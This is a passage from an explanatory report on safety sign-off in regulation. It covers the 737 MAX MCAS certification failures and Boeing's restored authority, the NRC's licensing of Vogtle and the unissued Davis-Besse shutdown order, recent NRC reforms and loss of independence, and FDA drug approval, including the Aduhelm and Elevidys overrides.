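Besides setting off MCAS, a broken angle-of-attack sensor can produce false airspeed and altitude readings and make the control column shake, which normally warns of a stall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with all of this at once. The NTSB compared the two fatal flights with the Lion Air aircraft's flight the day before it crashed, when MCAS had also activated. On that flight a third pilot happened to be in the cockpit,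 recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser. Each of the three crews reacted differently, and none reacted as Boeing had assumed.

The pilots also lacked alerts that might have helped them. The FAA had excused the MAX from modern requirements for crew alerts after Boeing argued that meeting them would be impractical and expensive. A separate warning, meant to tell pilots that the two sensors disagreed, did not work on most of the fleet. Boeing knew this but kept delivering the aircraft, and a member of its delegated sign-off unit who also knew did not tell the FAA.

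The mistake about pilots is the most troubling of the four explanations because an independent reviewer could have made it too. An FAA engineer with no ties to Boeing, following the agency's own guidance, might well have accepted the four-second assumption, and with it the hazardous rating and the single sensor. Aviation has one of the most exact acceptance criteria of any industry, and on paper the MAX met it. A dangerous product can meet a precise, sensible criterion agreed in advance if the facts used to apply it are wrong.

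Boeing had evidence that the assumption was unsafe, because a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. The conflict of interest, the scattered review and the unexamined redesign made it less likely that this evidence would reach someone who could understand it and refuse to sign off.

### The repairs

After the first crash, the FAA used its powers over aircraft already in service to send airlines an emergency directive, which did not mention MCAS. The agency grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. US airlines could not fly it again until November 2020.

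The FAA's account of the redesign (2022) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its control over the stabiliser as separate safety issues. Boeing changed the software so that MCAS uses both sensors. The FAA also had a board examine the new design separately from the office that normally oversees Boeing. The *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (FAA, 2022) found the changes safe and compliant, provided that Boeing and the FAA completed a list of further tasks.

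A December 2020 staff report from the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced this second review as well, in the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure.

That same month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law forbids interfering with unit members, including by putting undue pressure on them or giving them work unrelated to certification. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also repealed two 2018 provisions that had directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation. The law's most direct response to MCAS bars the FAA from delegating work on safety-critical design features until the agency has checked the underlying assumptions about human behaviour.

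The FAA took longer to put the law into practice. By late 2021 it had missed the deadline for reviewing its staffing needs, and its Boeing office was still investigating cases of undue pressure. In 2022 it issued a policy on interference with unit members. The Inspector General still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open. One is for the FAA to update its rule on changed products to deal with new technology. The other is to improve procedures, including written records of approvals, in the FAA group that evaluates pilot training. The official who agreed to take MCAS out of the manual worked in that group.

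### The door plug and the return of Boeing's authority

In January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA then limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* (2026). The blowout was a manufacturing failure, not a design failure, so the relevant approval was the individual aircraft's airworthiness certificate.

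Boeing's unit had not been issuing those certificates. The FAA had taken away its power to do so for the MAX in 2019 and, because of production quality problems, for the 787 in 2022. Government inspectors independent of Boeing were therefore signing for each new MAX when the accident happened, but this did not prevent it. The Inspector General later audited the FAA's oversight of 737 and 787 production and found weaknesses that limited the agency's ability to identify and resolve problems, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth.

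The FAA has since returned the power to Boeing in stages. It renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from 1 June 2025. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2025) said this would give its inspectors more time to watch critical stages of assembly, where they might catch a fault before the aircraft was finished.

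Because Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks, the agency could also compare production quality under each. In July 2026, it announced that it had seen similar quality over eight months, and it allowed Boeing to resume issuing certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July (FAA, 2026).

That is useful evidence for a fairly narrow claim. The FAA gave no figures in its announcement, and Boeing had a strong incentive to be careful while it was trying to regain its authority. The question behind an airworthiness certificate is also much clearer than the one Boeing's engineers got wrong in 2012. An inspector compares the aircraft with an approved design, while the engineers had to predict how frightened pilots would behave.

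The FAA has kept closer control over design approval. It certified another version of the aircraft, the MAX-7, on 3 August 2026, after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, safety assessments and human factors, and had required updates to the flight-control software and crew alerts before approving the aircraft.

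## Nuclear operating licences and the shutdown order that was not issued at Davis-Besse

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, delegates fewer of its decisions to industry than the FAA does. A plant's owner runs the tests and writes the safety analysis, but NRC employees decide whether the plant passes. Five commissioners, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, head the agency. Under the Atomic Energy Act, they can license a plant only if it provides adequate protection to public health and safety. Congress never said how much protection is adequate, so the commission has had to work that out in its rules.

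### Two routes to a licence

The older route, in Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, has two steps. The owner submits a preliminary design and gets a construction permit. While the plant is being built, the owner finishes the design and applies for an operating licence, which is permission to load fuel and run the reactor under stated conditions. Every American nuclear power plant before Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia started up this way, according to World Nuclear News' *Vogtle 3 approved to load fuel*.

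An owner on this route could spend billions before knowing whether the plant would ever run, and a regulator who refused a finished plant would also have to justify the loss of that money. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost more than $5 billion and never sold power commercially, largely because state and county officials refused to take part in evacuation plans.

Part 52, which the NRC adopted in 1989, moves most of the debate over a plant to the start of the licensing process. The owner applies for a combined licence, which NRC's *Generic Schedules* defines as permission to build a plant at a specific site and, under certain conditions, to operate it. The NRC settles the design before construction, so the only question left at the end is whether the owner has built the plant it promised.

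The licence contains a list of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria, known as ITAAC. Each entry has a commitment about the design, a way to check it and the result that counts as a pass. A simplified entry might require an emergency tank to deliver cooling water at or above a certain rate. The owner opens the valves, measures the flow and compares it with the number in the licence. An NRC engineer who would have preferred a higher number can't simply ask for one at that point.

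### Vogtle Unit 3

The NRC issued the combined licence for Vogtle Unit 3 in February 2012, after its commissioners voted four to one in favour. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, dissented because he wanted the owner to make a binding commitment to complete the safety improvements prompted by the Fukushima accident before the plant ran. His objection was recorded but did not stop the licence, since an NRC chairman has one vote and no veto.

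NRC's *Finding That All Acceptance Criteria Are Met* (2022) records that the 398 criteria were in an appendix to the licence. The owner sent the NRC a notice as it completed each one. Early in 2022 the owner postponed the start-up date, partly because some inspection records were missing or incomplete. When a regulator's approval is required, the applicant has to resolve missing paperwork before it can go ahead.

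Georgia Power announced on 29 July 2022 that it had submitted the last documents for Vogtle Unit 3 (*All ITAACs have been submitted for Vogtle Unit 3*, 2022). On 1 August the NRC's staff told the commissioners that inspections of the plant's operating programmes had found no significant problems needing special action (*Finding in Accordance with 10 CFR 52.103(g)*, 2022). Two days later Andrea Veil, who directed the NRC's reactor office, signed the finding. The operative part of the NRC's *Finding That the Acceptance Criteria in the Combined License Are Met* (2022) consists of one sentence stating that the criteria are met and another giving the date.

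After that, the NRC had no further findings to make before fuel loading, as Tom Fanning, the head of Vogtle's parent company, had explained in World Nuclear News' *First new Vogtle unit closing in on October fuel load*. The owner loaded the fuel in October 2022, and the reactor entered commercial service on 31 July 2023, about seven years late.

The NRC could decide in five days because its staff had been checking the work for years. In its official notice, the NRC (2022) based the finding mainly on the staff's review of the owner's notices and their own inspections of related work. For many of the 398 tests, the agency relied on the company's records and on what inspectors had seen of how the company produced them, rather than repeating the test.

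Veil had to decide whether the plant met each item on a list, without reconsidering whether nuclear power in Georgia was a good idea. If she had refused, she could have named the item that failed. This approach has the same weakness that the MAX exposed, because a plant can satisfy every item on a list that leaves out something important. The NRC does keep a general power to order changes or a shutdown if it learns of a danger later.

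### The safety goals

The detailed rules rest on two numerical goals that the commission adopted in 1986. One covers prompt deaths from a reactor accident, and the other covers later deaths from cancer. In each case, a nuclear plant should add no more than a thousandth to the risk that people nearby already face.

At the time, an average American's chance of dying in an accident of any kind was about 5 in 10,000 a year, and the chance of dying of cancer was about 2 in 1,000. The limits follow directly:

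Prompt death: 5/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 5 in 10 million a year

Cancer death: 2/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 2 in a million a year

The first applies to an average person living within a mile of the plant, and the second to the population within ten miles. Both are hard to calculate because they depend on the weather, the evacuation and much else. So the NRC usually uses two substitutes that depend mostly on the plant. Damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radioactive material less than once in 100,000 years. With about 95 reactors running, the first figure would allow roughly one damaged core a century across the country.

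The NRC uses these goals to judge whether its rules are strict enough and, with related guidelines, to assess proposed changes to a licence. A plant doesn't get a licence by meeting the goals or automatically lose one by missing them. Like the FAA's one-in-a-billion figure, they are not part of the legal text.

### After the plant starts running

A reactor licence controls the owner's daily conduct much more tightly than a type certificate controls Boeing's. It includes technical specifications, which set operating limits and what the owner must do when the plant breaks one. If an emergency pump fails, the specifications may give the owner 72 hours to repair it and require a shutdown if it is still broken. The licence sets this deadline in advance, so nobody has to persuade a regulator to act.

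Under section 50.59 of the regulations, the owner can change the plant without the NRC's prior approval only if the change leaves the technical specifications alone and passes eight tests. Four concern whether it would cause a more than minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident that the safety analysis covers, or in the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction in important equipment. Two concern whether it could produce a new type of accident or a malfunction with a different result. The last two concern the design limits of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, and the methods of calculation behind the safety analysis.

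Boeing had no equivalent written test when it made MCAS more powerful. A rule like 50.59 would at least have made someone answer whether a malfunction could now have a different result from those already evaluated. But under 50.59 the plant's owner answers such questions itself, and it can get them wrong. At the San Onofre plant in California, the owner concluded that its redesigned steam generators did not need full prior approval. A tube in one of them leaked in January 2012, less than a year after that reactor went back into service, and the owner closed the plant permanently in 2013. Critics said the design should have gone to the NRC first.

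Reactor operators have their own sign-off authority. The NRC licenses each operator individually after a written exam and a practical test, and only licensed operators and supervised trainees may handle the controls. A senior operator, who needs a higher licence, must be in the control room whenever the reactor is running. Under standard plant procedures, an operator who judges the reactor unsafe can shut it down without asking a manager, even though a day's lost output may cost the owner around a million dollars. Federal rules forbid the company from punishing employees for raising safety concerns.

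A reactor operator's authority to shut down the reactor is about as strong as an individual veto gets. The operator holds an individual government licence, the decision takes effect in seconds, and reversing it means restarting the reactor. But operators can act only on what they can see. Their instruments measure pressure, temperature and radiation, and none was designed to show the slow corrosion that developed at Davis-Besse.

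### The British approach

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation attaches 36 standard conditions to each site licence. Most of them let the owner decide how to build and run the site, but require it to make and follow adequate arrangements for matters such as training, maintenance and modifications, and to support its decisions with a safety case.

The regulator then sets hold points, stages that the owner can't pass without the regulator's consent. These can include pouring the reactor's foundations and bringing the first nuclear fuel onto the site. The owner also generally needs consent to restart the reactor after each periodic maintenance shutdown, whereas an American owner normally restarts after refuelling without new permission.

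British law also sets a different standard for how much safety is enough. Employers must reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. In a 1949 coal-mining case, the Court of Appeal explained that an employer can decline a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The regulator also has numerical targets. For a member of the public near a site, the annual risk of death from accidents there should not exceed 1 in 10,000, and the objective is 1 in a million. An employer that meets the objective must still reduce the risk further if that is reasonably practicable.

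An American owner that meets the rules has mostly done enough. If the NRC wants more than adequate protection requires, it generally has to show that the extra safety is substantial and worth the cost. A British owner has to keep looking for further safety improvements. Companies know more exactly what the regulator will accept under the American approach. The British approach catches hazards that no rule mentions, as long as the regulator has people able to argue about them, and it leaves more room for competent engineers to disagree.

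### Davis-Besse

In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around the metal tubes, called nozzles, through which control rods enter the top of the reactor vessel. If such a crack grew far enough, the pressure could blow the nozzle out and let cooling water escape. That August, the NRC sent other plants a bulletin asking those most likely to have the problem to inspect their nozzles by 31 December.

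One of them was Davis-Besse in northern Ohio, owned by FirstEnergy. The plant had to shut down for its nozzles to be inspected, and FirstEnergy at first wanted to wait until 31 March 2002, when it was due to refuel. Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) reported that by late autumn only Davis-Besse and one other plant had not done the inspections. Brian Sheron of the NRC's reactor office told the broadcaster that the December date had never been a regulatory requirement.

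The NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the plant down by the end of 2001 and sent it on 21 November to senior officials, who never issued it. After more talks with FirstEnergy, the agency accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a critical account of the episode, quotes the staff's explanation that "sufficient information is available to justify operation" until then. Ideastream reported that David Lochbaum, an engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, believed top regulators had overridden their own engineers' safety concerns.

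The plant shut down on the agreed day. On 7 March, workers discovered that boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten a cavity about the size of a pineapple into the steel top of the vessel. At that spot, only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the pressure, and it was not designed to do so. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) describes this as the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

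The lining held, and nobody was hurt. The corrosion had gone unnoticed for years, and the order would have brought its discovery forward by about six weeks. In November 2001, the NRC staff were worried about cracks, and nobody at the agency knew about the cavity. The outcome suggests that shutting a plant to inspect it can be very useful when the regulator doesn't know what is there, though it doesn't prove that the engineers who drafted the order had understood the danger.

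### The owner's costs

The NRC's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, reported on 30 December 2002 that the staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. According to a later NRC reply that sets out the finding, the staff were allowed to consider cost, since one of the agency's performance goals was to reduce unnecessary burdens on plant owners. But the bulletin was meant to establish by the end of December whether the most vulnerable reactors were sound. The Inspector General also concluded that the agency had come to require something close to absolute proof of a hazard before it would shut a plant, when the legal standard is reasonable assurance of safety.

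Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, rejected the Inspector General's report. He argued that it treated the draft order as the staff's final analysis, when the staff had prepared it as a precaution (NRC, 2003). The staff had said at the time that they were still talking to FirstEnergy and would consider new evidence for running the reactor past December.

He had a point about drafts, since agencies write orders they never use, and the threat of one may have led FirstEnergy to give up six weeks of its original plan. But the GAO's findings make it hard to accept that the final decision was sound. The NRC had no guidance on when to order a shutdown, so the staff borrowed guidance meant for licence changes. They did not always follow it and mostly failed to record how they had applied it. Their risk estimate was too low, yet it still exceeded the level the agency would generally accept.

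The lack of guidance on when to order a shutdown probably best explains why the order was not issued. Vogtle's owner had to show that it met 398 written criteria before it could load fuel. Davis-Besse was already running under a valid licence, so the regulator's staff had to justify stopping it, and they had no agreed test for doing so. A manager who signed the order would have had to defend a judgment about cracks nobody had seen, against a company that could give an exact figure for its losses.

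The licence's one exact criterion failed because it applied only once somebody had determined that the reactor was leaking. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, pointed out that the technical specifications required Davis-Besse to begin shutting down within six hours of that determination. The rule gave the owner no reason to look for a leak, and the expense of a shutdown was a strong reason not to find one.

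According to the GAO, an NRC inspector based at the plant was shown a picture of rust and boric acid on the vessel head during the refuelling shutdown in 2000. The inspectors did not grasp its importance or fully pass on the information, so, as with MCAS, the regulator had the information but it did not reach anyone who understood it. The NRC also asked fewer questions because it regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer.

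In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information about earlier inspections while the agency was deciding whether to order the shutdown. This counts in the NRC staff's favour, but it also shows how risky it is to accept an owner's assurances in place of an inspection. The NRC kept the plant closed until March 2004, which was much easier than shutting it down because the reactor was already off and FirstEnergy needed permission to restart.

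### Faster decisions since 2025

Davis-Besse exposed the NRC to criticism that it was too lenient with the industry, but in May 2025 President Trump accused it of being too cautious. The White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Executive Order 14300, 2025) says that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation, and that the agency guarded against remote risks without considering the drawbacks of caution. Safety advocates blame the lack of new plants on cheap natural gas, scarce financing and other factors outside the NRC's control.

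The order requires the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and on the continued operation of an existing one within 12. It also calls for a rewrite of the agency's regulations by November 2026. The order enforces the deadlines through the fees the NRC charges applicants, which are billed by the hour. The agency must recover nearly all of its budget through fees, with some exclusions (NRC, *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026*, 2026). Since 17 August 2026, the fee for a review has had a fixed cap.

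The deadlines now in force are narrower than the ones in the order. Under the *Generic Schedules*, the time limit runs from when the NRC accepts an application as complete enough to review until the final safety evaluation, which is the staff's technical verdict. The agency has left deadlines for the licensing decision itself to a future rule. A late evaluation triggers reporting requirements but does not approve the reactor by default, so a reactor still needs the NRC's approval. But a reviewer who has doubts in the seventeenth month is in a weaker position than before.

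Some NRC decisions have become quicker. Power Magazine reports that the agency renewed the Robinson plant's licence in under 12 months, a record for a second renewal. It will take years of operation to learn whether the faster reviews missed anything.

The commission has also shortened its public hearings. Under a rule described in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), most disputes over a licence should end in about a year. Hearings will start during the staff's review of the application instead of after it. The safety standards stay the same, but opponents may have to make their case before seeing the staff's conclusions.

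Another change affects the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that Congress set up to advise the commissioners. It can only advise, but its reviews gave the commissioners a second opinion from outside their own staff. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), a rule announced in November focuses the committee on new designs and significant safety issues. Its chairman supported the change. The policy makes sense if somebody can tell in advance which issues are significant, and the FAA's experience with MCAS is a reason to doubt that anyone can.

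Larger changes are still proposals. In July 2026, the NRC published a draft of more than 550 pages, described in Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The draft would let owners use numerical risk results to show that a change under 50.59 causes no more than a minimal increase in risk. Owners with an approved checking programme could also change some methods of analysis without the NRC review now required. Licence renewals would last 40 years instead of 20. NRC staff also proposed in February to cut direct inspection hours at a typical plant by 38 percent, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026).

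The rewrite has run late. In March the NRC said it would meet the November deadline, but by September the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed more than a dozen final rules for 2027, including the one proposed in July.

### Less independence from the White House

Congress created the NRC in 1975 so that the agency judging reactor safety would not also promote nuclear power. The executive order weakens that separation by instructing the NRC to consider the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security, as well as safety, when it makes licensing decisions. Benefits to the country are a better reason for leniency than one company's losses, but an official who wanted to keep a plant like Davis-Besse running could now cite an instruction from the President.

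*How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the White House's regulatory office must review the NRC's significant draft rules before the public sees them, and that the President decides if the office and the NRC cannot agree. Three current officials told Camacho anonymously that the agency makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department. The reviews have sometimes caused delays. A rule on fusion energy, for example, had been waiting since the previous July.

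Seth Cohen, an Energy Department lawyer, made the most blunt statement when he told a meeting to assume that the NRC would do whatever the administration told it to, according to records seen by ProPublica. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, testified that Cohen had separately talked about the agency rubber-stamping reactor designs that other departments had approved. Wright said he had objected. Another person familiar with that discussion says Wright misdescribed the remark. Under the rule the NRC finalised in October 2026, applicants can use test results from those departments but must still show that their commercial reactor meets the NRC's requirements (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

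Ho Nieh, who became chairman in January 2026, denies that any of this has compromised safety. "Independence does not mean isolation," he said in June (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute defends the agency more generally in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, arguing that the NRC has never been wholly independent and that this isn't necessarily a problem. Presidents have always chosen the commissioners, and Congress has always set the budget. Most of the complaints so far are about rules, staffing and appointments, which are weaker evidence than a licence granted over the reviewers' objections would be.

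The loss of staff may matter as much as the politics. The NRC lost more than 500 of its roughly 2,800 staff in 2025, including many of its most senior technical experts (Geiger, 2026, *The transformation of the NRC*). This leaves the agency with fewer experienced staff as it tries to make faster decisions about less familiar designs.

The commissioners' own position has changed most clearly. In June 2025, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, the first commissioner ever fired by a president. A year later the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in a case about the Federal Trade Commission, that a president can remove the heads of such multimember agencies without cause. Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026), in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*, report that Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent named the NRC among the bodies likely to lose their independence. The commissioners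 can still refuse a licence, and the statute still forbids running a reactor without one, but a commissioner who votes no now risks being fired for it by the President.

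## How drug approval works and what happens when reviewers are overruled

Like the NRC, the FDA has government employees decide whether a product may go ahead. FDA reviewers can't rely on a checklist like Vogtle's, because almost every useful drug injures some of the people who take it. They have to judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms, and they base that judgment mainly on clinical trials.

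### From the first human dose to the decision letter

A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and in animals. Before giving it to people, the company sends the FDA an investigational new drug application, which contains the results and a plan for the first trial. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA stops it, so at this stage the agency has a veto with a deadline. An ethics committee must also approve the trial.

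Human testing normally has three phases, and the FDA gives a typical size for each. Phase 1 involves 20 to 80 people and is mainly used to find side effects and a suitable dose. Phase 2, with a few dozen to about 300 patients, gives a first idea of whether the drug works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to about 3,000 patients. According to the FDA's *Drug Approval*, a case study, the trials take six or seven years and the agency's review takes six to 12 months.

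Before phase 3, the company usually meets with the FDA to discuss what the trials must show. The company names a primary endpoint, the measurement used to judge whether a trial succeeded, before anyone sees the results. This endpoint is the closest thing a drug trial has to an acceptance criterion.

The company then applies for permission to sell the drug. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. The FDA says it aims to act on at least 90 percent of standard applications within 10 months, and on priority drugs within six. If the agency misses its target date, the drug stays off the market.

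The FDA's *Step 4* describes a review in which a medical officer and a statistician examine the clinical trials, a pharmacologist examines the animal studies, and supervisors check the work in each discipline. Inspectors also visit trial sites to look for invented or missing data. The company produces the evidence, as in aviation and nuclear power, but FDA statisticians can rerun the analysis.

If the application raises difficult questions, the FDA may consult an advisory committee of outside experts, who discuss the drug and usually vote in public. The agency doesn't have to follow the vote. The review team then makes a recommendation and a senior official decides. The FDA sends the company either an approval letter or a complete response letter, which lists the problems that prevent approval of the application in its present form. The company can fix the problems and reapply, appeal the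 decision, or give up.

Legally, the Secretary of Health and Human Services holds the power to approve drugs and delegates it through the FDA commissioner to the officials who sign the approvals. Their superiors can still make the decision themselves. In 2011 Kathleen Sebelius, then the secretary, overruled the commissioner and blocked nonprescription sales of a morning-after pill to younger teenagers.

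### Why the law demands proof

In 1937 the FDA could seize Massengill's poisonous medicine only because the company had called it an elixir, which implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. The 1938 law required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. The FDA therefore let a drug called Lutrexin go on sale even after telling the manufacturer that its studies were too poorly controlled to support its claims, according to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc* (1973).

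In 1960 the Richardson-Merrell company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had been at the agency for about a month. She found the evidence of safety weak. To keep the drug from being approved automatically after 60 days, she declared the application incomplete, and did so again each time the company resubmitted it. Company representatives contacted her and her superiors about 50 times. Late in 1961, doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe limb defects in babies. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but fewer than 20 known cases were in the United States, where the company had handed out samples for testing.

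Kelsey didn't know about the birth defects when she first refused. She could keep refusing because the company had to give her a complete application, and she didn't have to prove that the drug was dangerous. In effect, the company needed her approval, although the law gave her only a veto with a deadline.

The U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) made that requirement law. They also required the FDA to refuse a drug if the agency had too little information to judge its safety, or if the company lacked "substantial evidence" that it worked. Thalidomide gave the bill its momentum, but nobody doubted that the drug was an effective sedative. The demand for proof of effectiveness came largely from Senator Estes Kefauver's earlier investigation of drug prices and unproven claims.

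Congress defined substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. A controlled trial compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't. Because the law used the plural, the FDA generally asked for two such trials. Since 1997 it has also been allowed to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, such as results from a closely related disease.

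The 1962 law also covers drugs already on sale. The FDA can withdraw an approval after giving the company a chance to be heard, but only the secretary, or an acting secretary, can suspend an approval immediately. An official several levels below the secretary can therefore approve a drug but can't immediately suspend its approval.

### The arithmetic of two trials

A useless drug can succeed in a trial by luck, for instance if the patients who receive it happen to be healthier. By convention, a trial succeeds if a useless drug would produce such a favourable result no more than 2.5 percent of the time. For two independent trials, the chances multiply:

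One trial: 0.025 = 250 in 10,000

Two trials: 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or about 6 in 10,000

These figures give the chance that a useless drug will pass. The chance that a drug that passes is useless also depends on how many of the drugs companies test work. Suppose they test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and each trial detects a working drug 90 percent of the time.

| | One trial | Two trials |
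|---|---|---|
| Working drugs that pass | 90 | 81 |
| Useless drugs that pass | About 23 | About 0.6 |
| Useless drugs as a share of those that pass | 20 percent | Less than 1 percent |

The second trial removes almost all the useless drugs, but it also rejects nine more good ones. If 500 of the 1,000 drugs worked, only about 3 percent of those that passed a single trial would be useless. The FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) therefore warns that the usual threshold may be too lenient for a single trial when there was little reason to expect the drug to work.

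The multiplication is valid only if the trials are independent. Two trials with the same design may share a flaw, much as two aircraft controllers may share a power supply. The draft therefore suggests that two different trials can be more persuasive than two identical ones.

The statistical test sets a precise limit on how often an ineffective drug could pass by luck, but passing isn't enough for approval. The FDA must also judge that the effect is large enough to matter to patients and that the benefits outweigh the risks, and it has no general formula for either.

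### Two ways to be wrong

The FDA can make a mistake by approving a harmful drug or by delaying a good one. A reviewer who cares about her reputation has more reason to fear the first mistake, because the victims can be identified, their doctors can report what happened and Congress can hold hearings. When a good drug is delayed, people die of the disease they already had, and usually nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved.

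Patients can make delays in drug approval more visible. In 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to drugs. In 1992, the agency introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company seek approval using a surrogate endpoint, such as a laboratory measurement, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must normally confirm the benefit in a later trial.

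In 1992, Congress also let the FDA start charging drug companies fees in return for review deadlines. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues used this change to estimate the cost of delay. They valued the gain to companies and patients from drugs reaching the market sooner at $14 billion to $31 billion, or 140,000 to 310,000 years of life at about $100,000 per year. They estimated that drugs submitted in the same period and later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000 years of life.

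The estimate of the health benefit is based on what buyers paid, so an expensive drug that does little can count as a large benefit. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found a different problem: drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers made corrections but stood by their conclusion. Both studies could be right, because faster review may save lives overall even if fixed deadlines push reviewers into some bad decisions. That is a reason to hire more reviewers before setting tighter deadlines.

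The right balance between approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones depends on the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the threshold that would minimise the combined harm from both errors. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they would let an ineffective drug pass 24 to 28 percent of the time instead of 2.5 percent. For prostate cancer, they would tighten the limit to between 1.2 and 1.5 percent. This is a reasonable argument for setting a different threshold before a trial, but it doesn't support relaxing the standard after seeing the results, as senior officials have sometimes done.

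### Aduhelm

In March 2019 Biogen stopped two identical phase 3 trials of its Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm because an interim analysis predicted failure. With more data, Biogen concluded that a high dose had slowed patients' decline by 22 percent in one trial. The other still showed no benefit. The FDA's clinical reviewers were impressed by the better result, but its statistical reviewer did not think the two trials together showed that the drug worked.

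In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence of effectiveness. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

The FDA approved Aduhelm in June 2021 by switching to accelerated approval, based on the drug's ability to clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. At the advisory committee's meeting, FDA officials had said they were not using amyloid as a surrogate endpoint, so the committee never voted on the argument the agency ended up using, and three members resigned after the approval.

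The switch was legal, and the theory behind it was plausible. Two later drugs that clear amyloid, Leqembi and Kisunla, modestly slowed patients' decline in large trials. But the FDA changed the criterion for approving Aduhelm after the trial results were in, which removes much of the protection a criterion is supposed to give. In 2022, congressional investigators called the approval process "rife with irregularities" and criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with Biogen, including on a joint briefing document for the FDA's advisory committee.

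Medicare, the public insurer that covers most Americans over 65, then refused to pay for Aduhelm outside clinical trials. Few patients took it. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the unfinished confirmatory trial that was supposed to justify the approval. The company said it wanted to spend the money on other Alzheimer's treatments.

### Elevidys

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about one boy in 3,300. Most lose the ability to walk by around 13, and the disease eventually kills them. Elevidys, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, is a single infusion of a virus that carries a shortened gene for dystrophin, the muscle protein these boys lack.

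Sarepta's first placebo-controlled trial of Elevidys found no clear benefit overall. Among boys aged four and five, those who received the drug gained 4.3 points on a movement scale, compared with 1.9 for those who received placebo. The company had not planned to test that age group separately, and only eight boys in it received the drug. In May 2023 the advisory committee voted eight to six for accelerated approval. The FDA's clinical, clinical pharmacology and statistical reviews did not recommend it.

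Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's centre for biological products, overruled the reviewers and approved Elevidys for four- and five-year-olds. He argued in *Center Director Decisional Memo* that for a fatal disease with few treatments, it was reasonable to accept a greater risk of approving a drug that didn't work. He left out older boys partly because the infusion produces antibodies that could prevent them from receiving a better gene therapy later.

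The confirmatory trial enrolled 125 boys aged four to seven. Treated boys gained only 0.65 points more than untreated boys, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. Among the four- and five-year-olds, for whom Marks had approved the drug, the advantage fell from 2.4 points to 1.32, and that gap could also have been due to chance.

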